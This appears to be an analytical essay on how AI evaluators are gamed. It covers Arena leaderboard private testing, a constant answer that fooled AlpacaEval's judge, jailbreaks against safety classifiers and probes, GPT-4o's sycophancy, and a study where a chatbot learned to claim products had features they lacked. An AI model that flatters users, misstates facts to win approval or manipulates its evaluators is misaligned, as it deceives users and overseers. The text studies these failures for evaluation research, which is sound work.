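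Real submissions also resemble each other, which leaves less room for luck. Suppose 1,000 models are all 80% accurate, and exactly one of any two models is right on 4% of the 10,000 questions. Luck then spreads their scores with a standard deviation of about 0.14 points, and the best of the 1,000 gains about half a point from it, compared with 1.6 points for the random guesses. In the photo competition, the best submissions got mostly the same items wrong.

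This evidence gives no reassurance about reinforcement learning, because a training algorithm may collect millions of scores and uses even tiny differences between them. In the photo competition, teams made about nine submissions each, and they wanted their models to work on new data.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by human votes. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time. Arena's main ranking isn't automated, but it shows what can happen when developers repeatedly query an evaluator that takes days to return a score.

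Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and could then choose which one to publish. They counted 27 versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

Choosing the best of many versions favours both lucky scores and versions that voters really prefer. The dispute that followed was largely about how strongly it favours lucky scores.

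Singh and colleagues simulated the gain but give inconsistent figures, about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 from testing 20 in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, and that the researchers chose those differences arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

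The organisers' figure is plausible as an estimate of the effect of luck alone. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high. Another 3,000 votes on that version from new visitors would halve the overestimate.

Singh and colleagues also tested this on Arena itself by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052. The organisers replied, correctly, that the 17-point difference is within the margin of error, which was about 20 points for each score. But four other models ranked between the two copies, so a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places by luck.

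When the researchers submitted two different versions of a larger model, the two scored 38 points apart. The organisers consider this kind of gain legitimate, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

The version of a model that wins the most votes on Arena may not be the best for other purposes. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on varying amounts of Arena data and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate against a fixed comparison model from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena's organisers object that an LLM judge decided these wins, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model would have gained with human voters.

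Llama 4 is a clearer example. Meta entered a different version from the one it released. Willison (2025) quotes the organisers as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". Fresh votes would not have corrected this, because new visitors would have liked the same things about the model.

Private testing also gives developers some of Arena's prompts. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three. In January, 7.3% of the prompts Cohere had received in December 2024 appeared again word for word.

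### What Arena changed

The organisers said that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and suspected that only some developers knew they could submit several versions. They recommended limiting the number of versions tested at a time, for example to three, and permanently publishing every score.

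LMArena (2025) updated its rules in September and accepted neither recommendation. The rules explicitly allow every developer to test several versions. If people voted on a model before its release, its score is preliminary until enough new votes arrive to correct for luck in the earlier ones.

By April 2026, the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also let developers offer a model to the public on Arena shortly before its full release. Developers have to confirm in writing that it is identical to the model they plan to release, and Arena removes it from the ranking if it turns out to be different. Once testing of a public model begins, nobody can stop it, so a developer can't withdraw a model that is doing badly.

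These rules would probably have prevented the confusion over Llama 4. A later version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still sets no fixed limit on private model versions and lets developers withdraw an unreleased model and keep its score private. Developers can therefore continue to choose the version that voters like best.

### A constant answer that beat real models

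Human votes are slow to collect, so developers also use automatic substitutes. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses an LLM judge to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. According to its developers, a run cost less than $10, and after a correction for answer length, its ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena's.

In October 2024, a program that gave the same irrelevant answer to every instruction reached a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval. The best verified score for a real model was 57.5%. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, designed the answer to confuse the judge about what it was comparing. Answers that relied on self-praise won less than 1% of comparisons.

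Most of the win rate came from a hand-written answer, which scored 76.8% before an automated search using the judge's replies added about 10 points. Keeping AlpacaEval's own instructions secret would not have prevented the search, because it used other, public instructions and anyone could query the same judge elsewhere.

That judge was a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, and newer automatic rankings work differently. AutoEval, which Arena introduced in July 2026, uses a reward model that Arena trained on millions of human votes, and it ranks a new model in under an hour. The reward model scores each answer separately, so an answer can't interfere with the evaluation of its rival as the constant answer did, though the reward model might still have other weaknesses.

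Arena's *autoeval scores* reports a rank correlation above 0.98 with human voting for models released after April 2026. When two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval picked the better one over 90% of the time. Most of those models were probably finished before anyone could tune them against AutoEval, so these figures measure its initial validity and provide little evidence of its robustness to such tuning. AlpacaEval also had a correlation of 0.98. Arena's main safeguard is to label the automatic scores and update them once enough people have voted.

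### The cost of revealing less

The most direct remedy is to limit the number of submissions. To keep the majority vote's false gain below one point on a test with 10,000 questions, the organisers could allow only about 10 submissions. Allowing 1,000 submissions would require about a million questions. A limit of about 10 would slow honest developers considerably, and the evidence from Kaggle suggests they rarely need such a strict limit. A limit also works only if the organisers can stop people opening extra accounts.

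Coarser feedback lets developers submit as often as they like, but it hides small improvements. Under the Ladder with a one-point margin, a team that improves its model by half a point at a time may need three improvements before the displayed score changes. The team wouldn't know which of its changes had helped.

When a leaderboard uses new questions, what a developer has learned about the old ones becomes less useful. Someone has to keep writing and checking the new questions, although automation can reduce the work. LMSYS (2024), the group that started Chatbot Arena, built Arena-Hard by automatically selecting prompts from 200,000 user queries.

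New questions also make scores harder to compare over time. Singh and colleagues simulated four models while the mix of tasks gradually changed. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking, because its earlier results didn't reflect how it would do on the new mix. This matters for Arena, where the share of English prompts fell from over 80% to nearly half in less than two years.

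Organisers can also keep a private pool of tasks and test each model on a random selection. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) analyses this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. It focuses less on leaked answers than on developers who work only on the kinds of task they expect to be tested on. If the developer doesn't know which tasks will come up, its best strategy is to prepare for all those that might. This serves the public only if the developer's guess about the test roughly matches what people need from the model.

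The evaluator also has to decide how many tasks to use in each round. A small selection gives a noisy score, while a large one soon shows the developer what the pool contains. In their model, the possible harm from this leakage is proportional to

$$\frac{kt}{kt+N}$$

where $k$ is now the number of tasks per round, $t$ the number of rounds, and $N$ the number of tasks that matter to society. If $N$ is 400 and the evaluator uses 32 tasks a round, the bound reaches half its maximum after about 13 rounds. With 4 tasks a round, this takes 100 rounds, but the scores are almost three times as noisy.

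The evaluator can counteract the leakage by identifying the kinds of task missing from the pool and adding them, but this may be too slow in practice. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. Their results come from theory and from simulations based on MMLU-Pro data, so nobody yet knows how real developers would respond.

Private pools also share a drawback with secret coding tests, which is that outsiders can't easily check them for mistakes.

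## Safety filters that check every message

A company that runs a public chatbot has to decide within moments whether each message is safe to answer, and human reviewers are too slow for this. A second model as capable as the first could check every message, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this might double the cost of running the chatbot.

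Companies use these filters mainly against a few extreme risks, such as requests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also train their models to refuse these requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get around a model's safeguards. Universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful questions in a field, are the most worrying kind because a weapons project would need answers to many questions.

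The model that a safety filter guards does not change during an attack. The optimisation pressure on the filter comes from users, who can reword a request until it gets through.

### A separate classifier

The most direct design puts a second, usually smaller, language model beside the main one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first system, which used two such models, called classifiers. One checks the user's message, and the other checks the answer as the main model writes it. After every token, the second classifier estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The user sees the text as it is written, so the classifier has to assess the answer before it is finished.

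The classifiers learn from a "constitution", a plain-English list of what is allowed and what isn't. For example, explaining the properties of household chemicals is allowed, but acquiring restricted chemicals isn't. A language model writes training examples for each item on the list. When a new threat appears, developers can edit the list and generate new examples.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 per report. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports showed a complete success, defined as getting answers to ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

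The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version with a different constitution, limited to chemical weapons. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones. It blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) spent their thousands of hours on the prototype, so the paper's best evidence of robustness comes from a different system than its low figures for running cost and added refusals.

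An LLM judge used a rubric to grade whether each attack had succeeded. Sharma and colleagues think the best reports mostly exploited this judge rather than getting past the filter.

### Why most alarms are false

Harmful requests are rare, so most of the messages that even a very accurate filter flags are harmless. Suppose one message in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million messages, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 9% of the flagged messages (95 of 1,095) are harmful.

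If $\pi$ is the share of messages that are harmful, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

Catching every harmful message would raise the filter's precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%, whereas halving its false-alarm rate would raise precision to 16%.

The rarity of harm also limits how many of a filter's refusals can be correct at a given refusal rate. If a filter refuses 0.05% of traffic and only 0.01% is harmful, at most one refusal in five can be correct.

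How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens after a message is flagged. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, passes a blocked request to a less capable model, so a user with a harmless question usually still gets an answer. A false alarm is then much less of a problem for the user than a refusal would be.

### Reading the main model's activations

As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. The simplest kind computes

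$$p=\sigma(w^\top x+b)$$

where $x$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability.

The main model computes $x$ anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's newer filters, gives an example based on an open model with 27 billion parameters. A probe on that model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many.

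Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one open with the same words, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 50% on the opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores. They also average the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training, so that it learns to respond to sustained evidence instead of one odd word.

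On about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, the probe did almost as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The exchanges were fixed in advance, so this comparison doesn't show how the probe would do against people trying to evade it.

Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built probes that look for cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini. They compared them with language models that had instructions to do the same job:

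| | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | Selected probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | 1 | less than 1/10,000 |
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Attacks missed, lowest and highest of five test sets | 6% and 21% | 2% and 42% |
| Weighted error | 2.04% | 2.64% |

The two are further apart than the last row suggests. Because attacks are rare, Kramár and colleagues weight a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This weighting is sensible for a live filter, but it means a probe can miss two fifths of the attacks in one test set and still have a weighted error below 3%.

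The probe would also raise too many false alarms if it worked alone. If one message in 10,000 were harmful and the probe flagged 0.7% of harmless messages, at most 1.4% of the messages it flagged would be harmful.

Probes are sensitive to changes in the kind of text they read. Some that worked on short prompts failed on very long ones. Training on long prompts fixed this but was 22 times as expensive. The selected probe, which finds the highest-scoring short stretch of text, did nearly as well after training only on short prompts.

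### Cascades

In a cascade, a first stage that takes little compute checks every message and passes suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage, because a flag only leads to another check.

Take the filter from the earlier example and put a cheap stage in front of it that flags 99% of harmful messages and 5% of harmless ones. For a million messages, the results are:

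| | Filter alone | Filter behind a cheap first stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages the expensive filter reads | 1,000,000 | about 50,100 |
| Harmful messages blocked, out of 100 | 95 | 94 |
| Harmless messages blocked | about 1,000 | about 50 |
| Share of blocked messages that are harmful | 9% | 65% |

The cascade is certain to save on the expensive filter, but it may not improve precision. The table assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. If the cheap stage also flags all 1,000 harmless messages that the expensive filter wrongly flags, the cascade will block them all, and precision will stay at about 9%.

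The cascade's detection rate is the first stage's rate multiplied by the second stage's rate on the messages it receives, here 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94. If the first stage caught only 90% of harmful messages, the cascade could catch at most 90%, however good the second stage was. The expensive second stage never checks an attacker's message that gets past the cheap first stage. The hybrid verifier for mathematics has the same structure, but its first stage almost never accepts a wrong answer.

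Kramár and colleagues let Flash decide the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain. They found that this combination had a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide.

Cunningham and colleagues report on four generations of Anthropic's filters. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

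| System | Compute, relative to the first | Traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the question | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade of classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

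The second system cost more because a larger model read the answers. In the third, a small classifier passed about 10% of traffic to a classifier three times its size. The small classifier still accounted for about 77% of the cost because it read all the traffic.

Replacing it with a probe removed most of that extra computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the final score is a weighted average of their two scores. The combination works well partly because a probe and a classifier make less similar mistakes than two classifiers do. If the first system added about the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the newest adds less than 1%.

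The fall in false refusals is less impressive than the fall in cost. Cunningham and colleagues compare the newest system's false refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But their rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the newest one.

The gain in robustness is also uncertain because the counts of vulnerabilities are small. Even if the newest system were as easy to break as the first, red-teamers would find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about 15% of the time. The results also depend on who the attackers are. Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to every question from the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

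Still, the filter became about 40 times cheaper than the second system without any visible loss of robustness, which is evidence against the claim that cheap evaluators are easier to game. The probe is cheap because it reuses computation the main model has already done. Cost still matters among evaluators of the same kind, since Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers, which cost more to run, were consistently more robust than smaller ones trained on the same data.

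### What a refusal gives away

Safety filters are among the easiest evaluators to query, because anyone with an account can send a request, see whether the model refuses, and try again. Attackers can also automate the search for requests that get through. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute announced a technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Developers can defend a filter by hiding its verdicts from users. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic tried this with a restriction on using Fable 5 to develop frontier AI models, then made the safeguard visible and apologised after complaints. The company warned users to expect more false positives as a result. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* quotes its explanation that invisible safeguards "can be targeted more narrowly". If users can see where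 a filter's boundary lies, the developer has to make the filter broader. Developers rarely state this trade-off so directly, though Anthropic was defending its own decision and gave no figures.

Its other filters have such a buffer by design, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". These filters also block requests that are probably harmless, so someone who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only those requests.

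Developers can also retrain the filter after each bypass. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on the model because Amazon researchers had reported one such bypass, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic maintains that the bypass exposed only routine defensive work, which much weaker models could also do.

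Developers can reduce false alarms later. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology filter and retrained the filter, which cut biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In September, Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1. Part of that reduction came from a rule change that lets users search for software vulnerabilities, so the 60% figure doesn't measure improved accuracy alone.

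Bounties pay people to find weaknesses in a filter before malicious attackers do. Anthropic's programme for its prototype classifiers paid $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour, which is cheap for skilled work. The company has opened another bounty for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5.

Account-level monitoring uses an attacker's repeated attempts as evidence. Red-teamers found about one high-risk vulnerability per 80,000 attempts across the four systems in the table. A harmless user who sends 1,000 messages to a filter with a 0.05% refusal rate should average about 0.5 refusals, so an account with 50 stands out. False alarms cluster, though, and a toxicologist may get dozens, which is a reason for a person to review an account before closing it. Attackers can make themselves harder to detect by spreading their attempts over many accounts or copying a jailbreak that someone else has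 found.

This second evaluator can be slow and expensive because it reviews only a few accounts and doesn't delay answers. It is also much harder to query, since the user may learn nothing until the account is closed. In at least one serious case, Anthropic blocked researchers who may have been using Claude for bioweapon research, as Tom's Guide reports in *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*.

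### Independent tests in 2026

In July 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI tested four leading models with 1,500 attacks each, 1,000 of them assembled at random and 500 with expert guidance. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these totals:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
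| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,200 |

FAR.AI used only publicly documented techniques and left out the more complex attacks that adapt to a system's replies, so it doesn't treat a result of zero as proof of security. It had also red-teamed versions of Anthropic's newer classifiers, so Anthropic may already have fixed weaknesses that FAR.AI's methods tend to find.

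The test covered complete systems, including the models' own training, so it can't show how much the filters contributed. FAR.AI credits the two strong results to several independent layers of protection. Gemini's result suggests that having a filter isn't enough, since Google had already deployed probes against cyber misuse in some Gemini products.

Government testers have seen similar differences. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that of two models released six months apart, the newer took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak, several hours instead of minutes. The institute still found a way past every system it tested. Anthropic says that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June retraining and considered both versions extremely strong.

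A filter covers only the subjects its developers train it to recognise. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on the narrow set of biological requests its safeguards covered, and about ten minutes on other harmful requests.

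## Early ratings and late outcomes

A safety filter can judge an answer before the main model has finished writing it, because the harmful content is in the text. Advice is harder to judge early because whether it was right depends on what happens after the conversation, as when a chatbot recommends a television or encourages someone to quit their job.

An evaluator that rates advice when the conversation ends can only score how good the advice seems. If it waits for the outcome, the rating may come too late for anyone to use.

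### A flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that when one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, the model wrote them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as exploiting the quirks of human evaluators to win approval, which makes it a form of reward hacking.

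OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy in the same week. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives more detail about training and review.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and they can rate an answer before they have acted on its advice.

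Before the release, OpenAI had these signals:

| Signal | What it showed | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good results, including on behaviour | Counted them in favour of release |
| A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users | Those users seemed to like it | Released the model because of them |
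| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the model felt slightly off, or worried about its tone and style | Overruled the testers |
| A test for sycophancy | No such test in the release process | Started adding one after the rollback |

Willison considers overruling the testers the biggest mistake. The mistake is easier to see in hindsight, since their complaint was vague and none had explicitly reported sycophancy.

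The A/B test measured much the same thing as the new reward, so it offered little independent confirmation. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If training had taught the model to win approval through flattery, the flattery would have counted as a success in the test. OpenAI needed an evaluator that measured something else, and the closest thing it had was the testers' impressions.

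The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's internal signals had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the fault reached many people in only a few days.

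The episode is only modest evidence that early ratings are easy to game. OpenAI changed several things at once, and neither of its accounts includes an experiment that separates their effects. Testers also sensed something was wrong before the release, and users recognised the problem within a weekend from the conversations alone. A specific test for sycophancy would probably have caught it without anyone waiting to see how the advice turned out.

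Some of the harms that worried OpenAI, such as emotional over-reliance, take longer to appear. The company promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, but neither account explains how it would measure that satisfaction.

### Whether sycophancy has fallen

OpenAI also promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good, and to let volunteers try some models before release. When training GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward.

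OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a large drop in sycophancy. On an offline test where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early tests with real users, the fast model's answers were sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% less often for paying users.

These figures may make GPT-5 look better than it is, because OpenAI had trained it to do well on this kind of score. *GPT-5s Are Alive* acknowledges the short-term improvement but raises the concern that training against obvious flattery will eventually produce flattery that users don't notice.

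OpenAI also continued to face pressure in the other direction from users' immediate preferences. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that many users had become attached to GPT-4o and complained about GPT-5's manner, so OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users. OpenAI then made GPT-5 warmer and said that internal tests had found no increase in sycophancy, in an announcement that a user quotes in the forum post *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*.

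In October 2025, OpenAI updated the model again after consulting more than 170 mental health experts about users in distress. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports a 65–80% reduction in unsatisfactory responses. LLM judges graded its safety tests.

Outside tests give a less encouraging picture of the industry as a whole:

- *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave users more supporting than opposing considerations. It found no significant trend in either direction since 2024.
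- *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored three generations of Google's Gemini models. Average sycophancy rose from 1.43 to 1.83 and then fell to 1.48, which is statistically indistinguishable from where it started.
- *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models in longer conversations. GPT-6 Astra was sycophantic in 27.4% of the relevant cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4%.

These results show that sycophancy hasn't disappeared, but they don't contradict OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o, because the tests use different measures and mostly different models.

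Reducing sycophancy can make a model more paternalistic, which a test of sycophancy alone would not detect. When *FIGS* added an instruction to put accuracy first, GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate fell to 3.1%, but its failure rate on a separate set of conversations that test for paternalism rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate on the same set rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

A sycophancy score is an early measure because it describes an answer, not what the user does next. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* also studied people's choices, and found that chatbots more sycophantic than any of the models it tested did not make those choices more polarised. Polarisation is only one kind of effect, but the finding means that a lower score doesn't automatically lead to better decisions.

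### Rating advice after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a much better controlled test of early feedback. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers and varied only whether the evaluator rated the advice before or after learning how the purchase turned out.

In each scenario, a customer has to choose between three products and has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the products' features but the customer can't. The customer asks for advice, then buys one product or none. A program calculates how well the customer did:

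- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1.
- Buying one that does scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

If the two 8K televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, a customer scores 1 for buying the cheaper one and 0.77 for buying the more expensive one.

Liang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, play the customer, compare the service of two chatbots and choose the better one. They then trained smaller models on 10,000 such comparisons. With immediate feedback, Llama chose straight after the conversations, whereas with hindsight feedback it first simulated the purchase and its outcome, such as whether a television really had 8K resolution.

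These are the results for a chatbot with 7 billion parameters after reinforcement learning:

| Feedback in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but their outcomes averaged −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of them bought something that didn't meet their requirement and would have done better by buying nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

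Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, about 100 per chatbot. The participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
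| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The early ratings of the two chatbots differed by 0.05, which chance could easily produce with about 100 people in each group. A developer who relied on these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

### Why hindsight helps, and where it fails

Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation and $s$ the facts about the products. An immediate rating reflects the value $U$ that the customer expects, given their beliefs $b(z)$ about the facts. A hindsight rating takes the facts from a simulation $P$ instead:

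$$V_{\text{immediate}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(z)}[U(s,z)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U(s,z)]$$

In both cases the conversation affects what the customer does, but it also shapes $b(z)$, so a chatbot can raise the immediate rating by giving the customer false beliefs. The chatbot can't change $P$ this way as long as the simulation doesn't use the chatbot's claims.

The main limitation is that the simulated consequences are predicted by a model and may be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation is safe from manipulation, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot says. Training with the weaker simulation in the table still gave a positive true score, which supports this argument.

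But a policy can exploit errors in a simulation without influencing it. Suppose a store's cheapest laptop lasts five years in the simulation but fails sooner in reality. A chatbot that recommends this laptop will get good simulated outcomes every time, so training will reinforce the recommendation. This is a systematic false positive, the kind of error that did the most damage in the arithmetic experiments.

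Hindsight also fails when the evaluator sees only part of the outcome. In one case, two dishwashers, priced at $770 and $950, met the customer's requirement. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback said the $950 one was the only suitable choice. The customer bought it, found that it met the requirement, and had no way to know about the cheaper one. In another version of the experiment, the evaluator learned about all the products, which should remove the incentive to hide one.

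Some consequences take a long time to appear. Liang and colleagues calculate how large an error this can cause when an evaluator compares two policies by looking only $N$ steps ahead. If each further step counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, the error is at most a share $\gamma^{N+1}$ of the largest possible difference between the policies. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 per month, looking a year ahead could leave an error of up to 25% of that difference, and looking two years ahead up to 7%. This calculation assumes that the simulated outcomes are accurate, which is harder to achieve the further ahead the simulation runs.

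Outcomes in the shopping task are unusually easy to simulate because the store already has the relevant information. An evaluator with access to the product list could have caught the false claims immediately. The experiment therefore shows that an evaluator is easier to game when it lacks information, and that supplying the information can help without a long wait. It is weaker evidence about career or health advice, where nobody has the missing information yet.

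### Biology tests and a laboratory trial

Developers also use early tests to estimate whether a model is dangerous. One worry is biological uplift, the extent to which a model helps someone do dangerous laboratory work that they couldn't otherwise do. The usual tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, consist of questions with known answers. Automatic grading makes them fast enough to run before every release.

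By 2025, leading models outperformed experts on several tests of biological knowledge, planning and troubleshooting. It was unclear whether this would help a beginner in a real laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks. The assessors didn't know which group anyone was in.

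The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%).

The models seem to have helped with some of the work. With them, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without, and did so about six days sooner. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. But the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

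Between the second and eighth weeks, people with access to the models came to think they were less helpful, while people without access became more confident that the models would have helped them. An early survey would therefore have overstated how useful people with access later found the models.

### Why the null result is imprecise

Nine successes among 153 people are too few to estimate the size of an effect with much precision. If two more people with language models had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it.

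Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Expert forecasters also expected much higher rates than occurred. With rates this low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would have needed about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%, based on the same kind of calculation used to plan it.

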